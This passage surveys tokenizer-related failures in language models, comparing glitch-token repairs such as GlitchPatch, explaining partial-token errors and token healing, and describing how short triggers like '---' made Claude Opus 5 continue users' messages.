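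In Llama 2, GlitchProber does this in layers 19 to 28, because changes closer to the output made the repair less effective. It fixed an average of 50.06% of the glitch tokens across five models. A cruder version, which used the same two constants for every model, fixed 36.79%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from simply adjusting the right neurons in the right direction.

In *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, Tang and colleagues introduced GlitchEdit, which mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of one to ten normal neighbours. It tries different proportions and keeps a mix if the model then behaves correctly. This needs no training and doesn't slow the model down afterwards. They designed it partly for safety, and in their tests it reduced the average share of unsafe replies from 96.36% to 2.87%. It is less clear why mixing in neighbours should help a model spell the token, since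 their spellings differ. In a model that uses the same embeddings for input and output, the edit also changes how readily the model writes the token.

GlitchCleaner, by Fan and colleagues, adds a small trained correction to some of the model's weight matrices:

W′ = W + λ (α/r) AB

W is the original matrix, which stays unchanged, and A and B are two narrow matrices that hold the correction. Their narrow side, r, and the scaling constant, α, are both 4. A 4,096 by 11,008 matrix in Llama 2 has about 45 million numbers, but its correction needs only about 60,000. The switch λ is 1 if the prompt contains a known glitch token and 0 otherwise, so the correction doesn't affect other prompts. Fan and colleagues trained the corrections on glitch tokens paired with the right replies and reported fixing an average of 86.88% of the tokens across five models.

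### Deleting the merges

A provider that changes a model's internals has to test the model again before redeploying it. Tang and colleagues therefore looked for a repair that leaves the model unchanged. Deleting the last merge that builds a glitch token should make the tokenizer produce the token's two parts instead.

The researchers deleted the last merge of every glitch token in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.8-27B, then repeated their three tests on both vocabularies. They also tried deleting the merges that build each token's two parts (two levels) and the parts of those parts (three levels).

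| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Glitch tokens before | 17.17% of the vocabulary | 11.86% |
| Glitch tokens fixed | 36.82% (about 8,100) | 40.73% (about 12,000) |
| Normal tokens broken | 9.73% (about 10,300) | 6.48% (about 14,200) |
| Glitch tokens after | 18.91% of the vocabulary | 12.74% |
| Fixed with two levels deleted | 33.14% | 44.23% |
| Fixed with three levels deleted | 37.84% | 38.61% |

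Deleting the merges fixed more than a third of the glitch tokens, but both models ended up with more glitch tokens than before. Some glitch tokens are steps towards normal ones, as "rastructure" is towards "Infrastructure", so deleting their merges also broke normal tokens. Normal tokens are far more numerous, so breaking even a small share of them outweighed the repairs. Deleting more levels of merges broke more normal tokens, and the number of levels that worked best for one model worked worst for the other.

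### Choosing a split for each token

GlitchPatch, published in October 2026, leaves the merges in place, so the tokenizer can still build "Infrastructure". After tokenization, a small program replaces the ID of each known glitch token with the IDs of normal tokens that spell the same bytes. It takes the replacements from a table that the provider prepares in advance.

To find a replacement for "rastructure", GlitchPatch goes through these steps:

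1. It looks for sequences of normal tokens that spell "rastructure" and add at most eight tokens to the prompt. These can be any normal tokens in the vocabulary, including ones that BPE didn't use to build "rastructure".
2. It ranks the sequences by how likely they are to cause trouble and keeps the best eight. The ranking uses three quick tests of each token and each neighbouring pair, with a small penalty for length.
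3. It asks the model to repeat, spell and count the characters of the string in each remaining form. A sequence that fails any of these checks drops out.
4. It tries the survivors in 12 more prompts, gives each a utility score, and picks the highest, provided that it is above 0.05.
5. It tests the winner with four new prompts. If the model fails any of them, "rastructure" keeps its original ID.

GlitchPatch doesn't try the runner-up after a failure in the last step, because with enough attempts a poor sequence might pass by luck.

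With the default settings, the utility score is

U = N_fix / 12 − 2 N_reg / m₊ − 0.02 Δ / 8

The model passes m₊ of the 12 prompts with the original token. N_fix is how many of its failures the new sequence corrects, N_reg is how many of its passes the sequence spoils, and Δ is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model passes eight prompts with "rastructure" and fails four. With invented splits and results, the scores might look like this:

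| Split | Failures corrected | Passes spoiled | Extra tokens | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "rast", "ructure" | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.0808 |
| "ra", "structure" | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.2475 |
| "r", "a", "struct", "ure" | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.2425 |

With each of these splits, the model would pass 11 of the 12 prompts. The split into "Ra" and "structure" is chosen because the formula penalises failing a prompt the model used to pass more heavily than it rewards passing one the model used to fail, and because the last split is longer. If the model fails all 12 prompts with the original token, m₊ is zero and the formula doesn't work, so GlitchPatch doesn't change the token. This happened with only about 0.1% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens.

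### How well the repairs work

Tang and colleagues compared the four methods on ten models. GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens, reducing their share of the vocabulary from 14.88% to 2.27%. The table also gives accuracy on the question-answering, copying and programming tasks from the previous section. The unrepaired models averaged 45.2% on those tasks.

| Method | What it changes | Glitch tokens fixed | Accuracy on the three tasks | Added delay | Preparation per model |
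|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | Activations | 24.63% | 46.8% | about 9.2% | 2.2 hours |
| GlitchEdit | Embeddings | 58.39% | 51.9% | none | 4.3 hours |
| GlitchCleaner | Weights, through a switchable correction | 70.73% | 57.9% | about 1% | 10.4 hours |
| GlitchPatch | Token IDs | 85.10% | 67.8% | under 0.1% | 0.9 hours |

GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens, because its table contains only glitch tokens and the model receives every other token unchanged. The advantage is small, since the other methods each broke only 182 to 713 normal tokens across all ten models.

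The 85.10% figure may somewhat overstate how well GlitchPatch works, because the method chooses replacements by how well the model repeats, spells and counts, and the final tests measure the same three skills with different wording. The 67.8% accuracy on the other tasks is better evidence that the repair is useful, though many requests still fail.

Tang and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted the 32 tokens after a glitch token in ordinary text. The repair didn't change these tokens, and GlitchPatch hadn't selected its replacements for this task. The loss on them fell by 3.8% on average, so the new split also slightly improved the models' predictions of the text that followed.

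GlitchPatch can't repair a token if its string has no other spelling in normal tokens. This was the case for 1,473 of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens, or 5%, mostly single bytes and other short units. A further 7.5% had alternatives but remained unrepaired, usually because no alternative was enough of an improvement. The success rate rose with the number of alternatives, from 85.4% for tokens with one to three to 98.7% for those with more than 50.

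The table works only for the version of the model that the provider tested. After any further training or change of vocabulary, the provider has to rebuild it, which took between about 20 minutes and two hours on eight powerful graphics processors. GlitchPatch also makes its replacements only before the model starts its reply, so it does not replace glitch tokens that the model writes itself.

### Why the older methods scored lower

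GlitchCleaner and GlitchProber scored 70.73% and 24.63% in this comparison, well below the 86.88% and 50.06% reported in their own papers. Both papers tested only repetition, whereas Tang and colleagues also tested spelling and counting. The extra tests don't explain the lower rates, because the two methods did slightly worse, at 68.3% and 22.9%, when Tang and colleagues counted only the tokens that failed repetition.

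The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference in repair rates either. Fan and colleagues reported that GlitchCleaner fixed 95.09% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B, while Tang and colleagues got 68.07% with the same method and model.

A more likely reason is that Fan and colleagues trained and tested their corrections on the same tokens with the same prompt, so the corrections could simply encode the right replies to the test requests. This is a reasonable way to repair replies to a fixed list of requests, but the success rate should drop when the wording changes.

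The lists of glitch tokens also differed. Fan and colleagues left out tokens that can't be turned into text or that the tokenizer never produces, while Tang and colleagues tested every entry. In Llama 2, Fan and colleagues found 4,743 glitch tokens and Zhang and colleagues found 6,425, probably in part because Fan and colleagues wrote the start of the answer for the model. Some of the tokens on Zhang and colleagues' longer list may have been borderline and fixable with a small change, which would have raised GlitchProber's score. Fan and colleagues took GlitchProber's percentages from the original paper without running it on their own list, so their claim to have beaten it by more than 30 points compares results on different lists of tokens.

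Tang and colleagues developed both GlitchPatch and GlitchEdit. They also had to choose settings for the competing methods and may not have found the best ones. GlitchPatch fixed the most tokens in each of the ten models, but its lead over GlitchCleaner varied from 5.4 to 23.9 percentage points, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the gaps between them.

### Same weights, same text

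When GlitchPatch fixes a token, the weights and the text stay the same, so the model must already have been able to handle the string, and the string can't have been too obscure or hard for it. This is also consistent with the explanation from training, since a model can have a useless embedding for a whole string and good ones for its parts.

GlitchPatch fixed 71.83% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens even when Tang and colleagues let it try only the top-ranked sequence for each token. The full method fixed 87.50%, but it tries up to eight sequences per token and could find one that passes by chance. GlitchPatch also fixed an average of 82.2% of the tokens that failed repetition, so it can't work mainly by making letters easier to count with shorter tokens.

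Most glitch tokens can be repaired by splitting them the right way, but there is no simple rule for finding that split. Replacing each of Qwen's glitch tokens with the two parts from its last merge fixed 41.86% of them, without harming any normal tokens. Splitting them into single bytes fixed 51.29%, even with no limit on length.

The repair also depends on how well the model handles splits that it rarely or never saw in training. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) traces this ability to the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Base models tended to treat an unusual split as misspellings and continue with nonsense, so GlitchPatch might work less well on them. The ability also varies between languages, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

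### Building a better vocabulary

Developers of new models can prevent many glitch tokens by building the vocabulary from the same kind of text the model will train on, as the developers of GPT-NeoX did. But a small sample can still contain one project that repeats its own names thousands of times. Chizhov and colleagues built a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens from 0.25% of the code they then trained a small model on. They tested the 646 most suspicious tokens and found that 640 were under-trained.

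To avoid this, they changed how BPE chooses its next merge. Ordinary BPE picks the pair with the highest count F. Their best version picks the pair with the highest value of

F × log R × L

R is the number of projects that contain the pair, and L is the number of programming languages. A pair that occurs in only one project scores zero, however often it occurs there, because log 1 = 0. With this rule, only 44 of the 646 most suspicious tokens were under-trained. Most of the others were merge leftovers such as "OOLEAN", from "BOOLEAN". The new vocabulary also encoded code slightly more compactly, and the tokenizer ran just as fast.

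The true improvement may be larger, since nearly every token tested in the ordinary vocabulary failed and there were probably more beyond the 646. But the models had only 100 million parameters and the text was all code. For ordinary text, Chizhov and colleagues suggest counting books or documents instead of projects, but they haven't tried this.

*MUTANT* (2025) describes a different change, in a tokenizer for Indian languages. The tokenizer reserves the last 10% of its vocabulary for multi-word phrases instead of the increasingly rare word pieces that ordinary BPE would add. In models with about a billion parameters, this left far fewer tokens with embeddings close to those of unused dummy tokens. That is a good sign, but embeddings alone don't show how the models behave.

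Developers can also prune a vocabulary after building it. When Chizhov and colleagues removed tokens from their ordinary vocabulary, starting with the most suspicious, removing the first 2,000 did not change how compactly it encoded text. Careless pruning causes the same problem as deleting merges, because longer tokens may be built from the removed ones. The method in *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) avoids this by removing only tokens that aren't part of any longer token. *Pruned BPE* (2026) instead hides rarely used tokens from the model, so the tokenizer can still use them to build longer ones.

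Pruning by frequency alone can also remove tokens that developers want to keep. *Dynamic-Programming-Guided Hierarchical BPE and Empirical Analysis of Vocabulary Pruning* (2026) gives the example of runs of spaces, which programmers use to indent code, and exempts tokens that begin with two spaces.

### Varying the splits, or reading bytes

A model can also learn from several splits of the same text, for example seeing "revolution" as one token in one sentence and as "re", "v", "ol" and "ution" in another. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with about a billion parameters on word puzzles. When they trained it only on the canonical splits, testing it on random splits reduced its accuracy by 29.8%. Training on varied splits made it much more robust, without making it worse on canonical ones.

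Steger and colleagues measured the effect of unusual splits but didn't test glitch tokens. *Pretraining Language Models with Subword Regularization* (2026) cites earlier evidence that varied splits help with rare words. Varied splits should also help with merge leftovers. If the tokenizer in the earlier example sometimes split "lynx" into "lyn" and "x", the model would see the leftover "lyn" more often. But varied splits can't teach a model a token like " SolidGoldMagikarp" if the string never appears in the training text.

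A model that reads single bytes has no glitch tokens, because its vocabulary has only 256 entries, most of which occur very often in training. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared byte models with models that use ordinary tokens, at sizes from 200 million to 3 billion parameters. On a test of manipulating letters and words, the byte models scored above 99% at every size, while the others scored between 70% and 81%.

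The drawback of byte models is that they need more computation. An ordinary token holds about four bytes, so a byte model processes about four times as many positions for the same text. Wang and colleagues found that byte models predicted text better than ordinary models with the same number of parameters, but worse than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) likewise describes byte models as consistently less efficient to train.

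*Bolmo* (2025) points out that UTF-8 still acts as the tokenizer for these models, which are often called "tokenizer-free". Some newer designs also group bytes into longer chunks inside the model. Unlike BPE tokens, these chunks don't come from a fixed list, so no chunk has its own embedding row that training could miss. Wang and colleagues' models add learned vectors for short sequences of bytes, and some of those sequences must be rare. But the models also receive the embedding of each byte, so they don't depend only on the vectors for rare sequences.

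## Spaces, typos and split words

A model can also fail on common, well-trained tokens when they form an unusual sequence, and one stray space may be enough. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) shows this with GPT-2 and the opening of a proverb, "In the kingdom of the blind, the". GPT-2 finished it correctly with " one-eyed man is king." When the prompt ended with an added space, GPT-2 wrote "ills of the world are seen". The space reduced the probability of "one" from 98% to 0.00005%.

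### Prompts that end partway through a token

GPT-2's vocabulary contains both " one" with a leading space (token 530) and "one" without it (token 505). The tokenizer normally attaches a space to the word after it, so in GPT-2's training text "one" almost never came after a lone space (token 220). A prompt that ends in a space has that lone space as its last token. GPT-2 can still generate "one" next, but it has learned that this sequence is rare.

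Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial-token problem. It can arise when the tokenizer splits the full text differently from the prompt and the continuation taken separately:

encode(prompt + continuation) ≠ encode(prompt) + encode(continuation)

"Encode" stands for the tokenizer's output, and the plus sign joins two pieces. The software tokenizes the prompt before the model writes anything, so the end of the prompt is always the end of a token, even if the prompt stops in the middle of a word.

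The rules of probability show that 0.00005% can't be a sensible prediction about the text. For a model that worked with characters,

P(" one") = P(" ") × P("one" after " ")

The probability of a space can't exceed 100%, so if " one" has a probability of 98%, "one" must have a probability of at least 98% once the space is there.

Llama 3.2 1B makes the same kind of error in the middle of a word. After " natural language", it gives " processing" a probability of 78.8% and " processin" about 0.001%, although any text that starts with " processing" also starts with " processin". When Xu and colleagues ended the prompt with " processin", the model gave "g" a probability of only 0.2%. The tokenizer split the fragment into " process" and "in". It would have used the single token " processing" for the whole word, so the model treats these two tokens as evidence that the next letter is not "g".

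Programmers have known about this problem for years. Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, asked StableLM, an early open model, to complete a link cut off after "http:". It added a space before the two slashes, which broke the link. The vocabulary has a single token for "://", so in training the model saw a separate colon only where no slashes followed. When they removed the colon from the prompt, the model wrote a valid link. They also found that about 70% of the 10,000 most common tokens in this vocabulary are the beginning of a longer token, and any of these can bias the continuation if it comes last in a prompt.

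### Token healing and exact sampling

Lundberg and Ribeiro's remedy, token healing, moves the end of the prompt back by one token:

1. Tokenize the prompt and remove its last token.
2. Let the model choose the next token, but only from those that begin with the removed text.
3. Continue as usual.

In the proverb example, token healing removes the lone space and makes the model choose a token that begins with a space. The most probable such token is " one", so the model completes the proverb correctly.

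Removing one token in token healing isn't always enough. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", ",", " wor" and "l". Token healing removes the "l", but after " wor" the most probable token that begins with "l" is "l" itself, so the model picks it again and then writes "worlwide". The error comes from the boundary after " wor", which token healing leaves in place.

An exact method considers every way of tokenizing the prompt together with what might follow. The probability it needs is

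P(continuation | prompt) = P(text starts with prompt + continuation) / P(text starts with prompt)

To calculate the probability that a text starts with "Hello, worl", Vieira and colleagues add up the probabilities of the token sequences that begin with those characters, where only the last token may extend past the final "l". The sequence ending in " world" accounts for 98.2% of the total and the one ending in " worldwide" for 0.7%. Sampling a sequence in these proportions nearly always gives "Hello, world", and the model can continue normally from there.

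The number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the prompt, so most prompts have too many to list. Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, keep only the sequences that the tokenizer could produce. In BPE, a sequence passes this test if every pair of neighbouring tokens in it does, so the check is quick. The remaining sequences are the same for most of the prompt and differ only in the last few tokens. For excerpts of 100 characters, their method, ByteSampler, processed an average of 0.72 more tokens than usual.

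Hayase and colleagues cut English documents at random characters and had OLMo2-1B predict the next character. The model was right 29.5% of the time with no remedy, 71.6% with token healing and 81.6% with ByteSampler. Most of these cuts fell inside words, where few English speakers would end a prompt on purpose. On the same kind of test in Chinese, Qwen3-1.7B scored 32.8%, 49.2% and 52.7% under the same three conditions.

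### Code, Chinese and German

People writing in English can avoid the problem by ending a prompt with a complete word and no space after it. That advice doesn't work in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, or in code, where one token often holds several punctuation marks. Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token, depending on the tokenizer. In German, where writers join words into longer ones, the figure was 3% to 38%. In code, more than half of punctuation marks ended inside a longer token with every tokenizer except Gemma's.

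They then built prompts that stop at such boundaries. Each prompt gave the model a full sentence or piece of code, asked it to repeat the text, and supplied the beginning of the copy. A model that copied perfectly would score 100%. For comparison, they moved the end of the prompt back to the nearest token boundary. The table shows the results for Qwen3-32B.

| Text | Prompt ends inside a token | Prompt ends between tokens | With token healing | With ByteSampler |
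|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 15.4% | 93.9% | 99.1% | 100% |
| German | 16.4% | 89.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
| Code | 5.1% | 88.5% | 94.1% | 100% |

In one Chinese example, the copy stopped after "it is", and Qwen should have continued with "an archipelago". The tokenizer joins the characters for "is a" into one token, and Qwen left out the "a". In other cases, models added a space or skipped a punctuation mark.

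Xu and colleagues chose only prompts that expose the problem, so the 5.1% doesn't measure Qwen's accuracy on code in general. Copying is also an unusual task, but the effect isn't limited to it. When they asked Qwen to complete a program from a description, it gave the expected continuation 5.2% of the time after a partial token and 71.0% of the time otherwise.

Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and often worse. Xu and colleagues suggest that a larger model learns more thoroughly how the tokenizer usually splits text, and therefore gives the unusual sequence a lower probability. DeepSeek's developers tried to prevent the problem by randomly splitting some punctuation tokens during V3's training, but published no comparison showing whether this helped.

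People who use a chatbot rarely run into partial tokens, because the chat template puts an end marker after their message and the model doesn't have to finish their last word. Programmers who use autocomplete run into them more often. Jacob Jackson of Cursor, an AI code editor, warns that tokenizing what the user has typed gives wrong results when the cursor isn't at a token boundary. Sweep's *Using token healing to teach LLMs to spell* describes a case where the company's own completion tool added a colon after "Nod" when the programmer wanted an "e".

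Such failures meet all three conditions for an accidental trigger. A programmer who pauses after "def main()" and the people who built the editor both want the colon that comes next. Moving the end of the prompt back by a character or two usually corrects the answer without changing what the programmer means. The shift in accuracy is also sharp, since the same model goes from almost always right to almost always wrong.

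Models that read and write single bytes have no partial tokens, but converting a finished model to bytes can introduce a different fault. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) reports on a converted model with 27 billion parameters. In one test at temperature zero, it wrote up to the length limit without giving an answer on 34 of 198 questions, while the original model answered all of them. The paper attributes this to training that never showed the converted model how a very long answer ends.

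### Unusual splits within the prompt

Models are much better at reading unusual token sequences than at writing them. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng and colleagues) tested three assistants on questions from 20 English benchmarks. It left the text unchanged but split the tokens at random or into single characters. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi) ran a similar experiment with six tasks in 27 languages. The table shows how much of its usual score each model lost.

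| Model | Languages tested | Loss with random splits | Loss with single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | English | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27 languages | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27 languages | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27 languages | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B appears in both experiments and lost about twice as much in the multilingual one. The tasks differed too, but English was also among the most stable languages in Ghosh and Jyothi's own tests. To check whether longer token sequences caused the losses, they used only splits with at most 5% more tokens than the normal one. Accuracy on multiple-choice science questions still fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but stayed almost the same in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and Chinese (86.9% to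 86.7%). The average loss across the 24 languages in this check was about 2.8 percentage points, so where the token boundaries fall matters even when the length barely changes.

The two teams disagree about which tasks suffer most. Zheng and colleagues found that models did better when writing a short answer than when picking an option, perhaps because models write in normal tokens and can then build on their own words. Ghosh and Jyothi found that short-answer tasks generally suffered more, but theirs involved solving mathematics problems and finding a passage in a text, which may depend more on reading every detail correctly.

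Larger models handle random splits better, though size doesn't help with partial tokens. On the mathematics problems, the loss from random splits fell from 21.1% in Qwen3-4B to 16.2% in Qwen3-14B. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on English questions with up to 30 differently split copies of each, which raised its accuracy on randomly split questions in all languages from 71.8% to 74.8%. Its accuracy on normal text also rose, from 78.3% to 81.8%, so the gap didn't shrink.

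Assistants seem to mistake unusual splits for misspellings, as base models do, but they still answer instead of continuing with nonsense. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to repeat oddly split words, and it got 92.0% of them right. When they gave it a misspelled word and an oddly split one and asked which was misspelled, it chose correctly only 55.8% of the time, little better than guessing. The base model had similar scores on both tests, so it recognised the words about as well. The assistant's clean replies depend partly on having a template that separates the question from the reply. When the researchers trained a small model on instructions without one, its replies to oddly split prompts were mostly not English words.

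In some tasks, a model does worse with the normal split than with another one. Llama's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so it cuts 1000000 into "100", "000" and "0". When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right instead, as people do with commas, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Many of the wrong totals therefore count as accidental triggers, even though the input looks ordinary, because the user asks in good faith, everyone wants the right total, and regrouping the digits doesn't change the question.

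Random splits meet the conditions less easily because users can't send them by accident. They reach a model mainly when a developer changes the tokenizer or applies a repair such as Tang and colleagues' GlitchPatch.

### Formatting

The layout of a prompt can also affect the answer. The most striking figures are from older models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes tests in which Sclar and colleagues changed details such as spacing and separators in prompts that included worked examples. Llama-2-13B's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points with the format. GPT-3.5's varied by up to 56 points on one task, but the median across 53 tasks was 6.4. These figures compare the best format with the worst, so a slight change to a reasonable layout should usually make less difference.

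Later models are less sensitive, but the effect hasn't gone away. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a comparison of plain text and three common markup formats in which GPT-4 depended less on the format than GPT-3.5 did. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the character that separates the worked examples can shift accuracy by 30 points. Research cited in *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) found that an extra space or a polite phrase can also change a model's predictions.

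A change in average accuracy doesn't show whether any single prompt has a sharp trigger. Suppose a new layout lowers a model's score from 80% to 70% on 100 questions. The model may now always fail ten questions that it always answered correctly before, which makes the layout an accidental trigger for those ten. Or its chance of a right answer may have fallen from 80% to 70% on every question, which is a gradual loss. Researchers have to ask each question many times in both layouts to tell which has happened. The published averages can't distinguish the two, although a drop of 30 points or more makes it likely that some questions have sharp triggers.

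### An irrelevant sentence

People often include details that have nothing to do with their question, and models sometimes use them. *DAGGER* (2026) tested this by adding irrelevant information to mathematics problems in Bangla. On one set of problems, Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 13.0%. If the problems were otherwise the same, the additions made it fail at least three-quarters of the problems it had solved before. Llama 3 8B lost only 3.2 points on another set, but it had solved only about a quarter of those problems without the additions.

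Models that reason before answering did better but still lost 14 to 20 points, and they used about five times as many tokens as the others. The most harmful additions were quantities that belonged to someone or something else in the story. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two irrelevant details to school problems reduced the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. These were the best models in that comparison, so the weakness isn't confined to small models.

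*Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a reasoning model, on simple sums with an added sentence, such as one about the probability that a cat has a certain weight. The model attended much more to the added sentence when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. This fits the idea that the sentence misled it, but the attention may not have caused the error, because a model that was already going to use the wrong number would also attend to it.

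All three conditions hold when a model reliably solves a problem without the extra sentence but fails with it. Everyone, including the user, wants the right answer, and deleting the sentence doesn't change the question. But researchers wrote these sentences to distract models, so the error rates don't show how often the details people really include cause failures.

### Patients' messages

Ideally, a medical model should give the same advice to patients who describe the same symptoms in different ways. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) reports that models changed their treatment recommendations more than clinicians did when only the patient's gender or the style of the language changed. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), which also compared models with physicians, gives an example in which GPT-4o and four other models answered "no" when asked whether a patient needed medical resources. All five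 answered "yes" after a rewrite made the patient sound uncertain, while the physicians' majority opinion stayed the same.

This example meets the third condition only if the rewrite kept the meaning. A patient's uncertainty can be useful information, and a cautious doctor might order a test because of it. The physicians' unchanged verdict suggests that the uncertainty shouldn't have mattered here. It is unlikely that all five models changed their answer by chance, but the case was picked as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how common such reversals are.

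Typos are a simpler case, because correcting the spelling almost never changes what a patient means. They also change the tokens, usually by breaking a word into several pieces, but models seem to cope fairly well. *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025) describes them as surprisingly robust to misspellings and slang in patients' accounts, but says that irrelevant details can mislead them. Zheng and colleagues also found that assistants can answer a question well even when they take much of it to be misspelled. Patients who write in other languages may be less protected if typos in those languages do as much harm as the unusual splits that Ghosh and Jyothi tested.

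## Unfinished messages that make an assistant write the user's part

The chat template puts an end marker after every message, so an assistant should treat even a half-written message as complete and reply to it. In July 2026, people found short messages that made Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 5 continue the user's message instead of replying. One was "see the below" followed by a dash. Another was only three hyphens, which make a horizontal line in Markdown formatting.

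The sensible reply to either message is to say that something seems to be missing. Opus 5 sometimes did so, but it also wrote essays, short stories, technical documents and questions like those users ask. Most of the people who reported this were experimenting, but anyone could send such a message by accident, for example by pressing send before pasting in a text.

### Invented letters and questions

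Nicholls, a doctoral student in social psychology, gives the fullest account of the replies in *What Claude saw below*. Nicholls sent "see the below" with a dash, and Claude replied that nothing had arrived. Nicholls then asked for a new reply to the same message and got a short biography of their late father, a science fiction critic. Everything in it was true, though Nicholls couldn't remember telling Claude more than their father's name and profession.

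Further attempts produced a request to make a duck story darker and a journal's rejection letter for a study Nicholls had never carried out. Many of the replies used names and projects from Nicholls's life because Claude's memory feature, which adds notes about the user to the prompt, was on.

A later version of the essay, *What Claude Saw Below*, dates the first posts on X about the effect to 27 July. One of them suggested that Claude was treating the user's turn as unfinished. On 28 July a blogger measured the effect in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a post on Austin's Nerdy Things. The "see the below" version reached a larger audience the next day.

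Some users feared that they were reading other people's chats. The LessWrong post *Opus 5 Glitch Text* describes the same first impression but concludes that Opus 5 was completing an unfinished message. Nicholls can't rule out a leak but considers it extremely unlikely. The invented users wrote in Claude's style, with its favourite words such as "genuinely" and "load-bearing", and some of their messages contained details of Nicholls's life that no stranger would have typed. A model trained on many conversations can also write a plausible user message without copying a real one.

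The blogger's results make a leak even less likely. The effect appeared on both Amazon's and Anthropic's servers, so both companies would have had to mix up their customers' requests. Also, nine of the 27 titled replies to three hyphens were about maps, and a random sample of real chats would be unlikely to contain so many.

### Which messages triggered it

The blogger made 649 calls to Opus 5 through Amazon Bedrock, a service that runs other companies' models, and 720 through Anthropic's own interface for programmers. The Bedrock calls had no system prompt, the instructions that an operator normally puts before a conversation. In one early test, 72 calls compared different short messages:

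| Message | Average length of reply (tokens) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two hash signs ("##") | 1,849 | Documents |
| Ten hyphens | 1,399 | Documents |
| Three hyphens ("---") | 1,326 | Documents |
| Three underscores | 666 | Documents |
| Three equals signs | 464 | Documents |
| Three asterisks | 254 | Documents |
| The HTML tag for a horizontal line, "...", "1.", ">" or a vertical bar | 84 to 223 | None |
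| Two hyphens ("--") | 96 | A note that the message looks empty |
| One hyphen | 91 | A note that the message looks empty |
| "hi" | 34 | A normal greeting |

Poorly learned tokens are an unlikely cause, because strings like "##" and "---" are extremely common in documents and code. According to the blogger, the trigger has to be valid Markdown. Three hyphens make a horizontal line in Markdown and two don't, while the HTML tag for the same line doesn't trigger the failure.

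That rule doesn't quite fit the table. In Markdown, ">" starts a quotation and "1." starts a numbered list, but neither triggered the effect. Three equals signs did, although they have no special meaning in Markdown without a line of text above them. A simpler common feature may be that people type the triggers in plain-text files just before a new section.

The averages are also rough. With 72 calls spread over at least 15 messages, each message got about five calls at most. When the blogger sent three hyphens ten times, the replies ranged from 17 to 4,867 tokens, and all ten ended normally. A single long reply could change the order of the triggers. Three asterisks may not be a trigger at all, since their average is so close to those of the harmless strings. The difference between three hyphens and two is more reliable, because the blogger also saw documents after three hyphens in many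 later calls.

Three hyphens and the HTML tag for a horizontal line mean the same thing to someone who wants the line, but swapping one for the other sharply changes how often the failure happens. Three hyphens therefore count as an accidental trigger, even though they don't cause the failure every time, provided that the sender isn't hoping for a strange reply.

### Where the reply picks up

Some of Opus 5's replies began in the middle of a word or with a bare colon, as if the model were finishing somebody else's sentence. The blogger considered whether part of the hidden chat template was leaking into the reply or the model was continuing the user's text.

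To find out, the blogger sent the start of a file header, a block of settings that often comes at the top of a web page's source file. The message was three hyphens, with "layout: post" on the next line. Replies began with "_id:", "_title:" and "_categories:", which make little sense alone but form plausible names for further settings when added to "post", such as "post_id:". A leaked template would contain the same text whatever the user typed, so it could not complete the user's last word.

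This result doesn't rule out a different fault, in which the server software loses the end marker after the user's message. Opus 5 would then be right to continue the text. But the blogger also sent "The quick brown fo", which stops mid-word, and Opus 5 asked for clarification 12 times out of 12. If the end marker had been missing, the obvious continuation would have been "x". When a file header broke off similarly, at "title: The Carto", Opus 5 did continue, for example with a title about a cartographer's confession. To explain these results, a server fault would have to affect file headers but not ordinary sentences, on two companies' systems.

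The best explanation is that Opus 5 was continuing the text, as a base model does. Training on conversations makes a reply more probable than a continuation, but the model can still continue text. A file header or a lone divider looks so much like the start of a document that a continuation can become more probable than a reply. An ordinary sentence that breaks off looks more like a message that someone sent too early.

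This explanation also fits what other users found. According to *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, "see the story below" produced a story and "see the math proof below" produced a proof, though not a very good one. Prompting methods from before ChatGPT, when people had to write the beginning of the text they wanted, also worked well.

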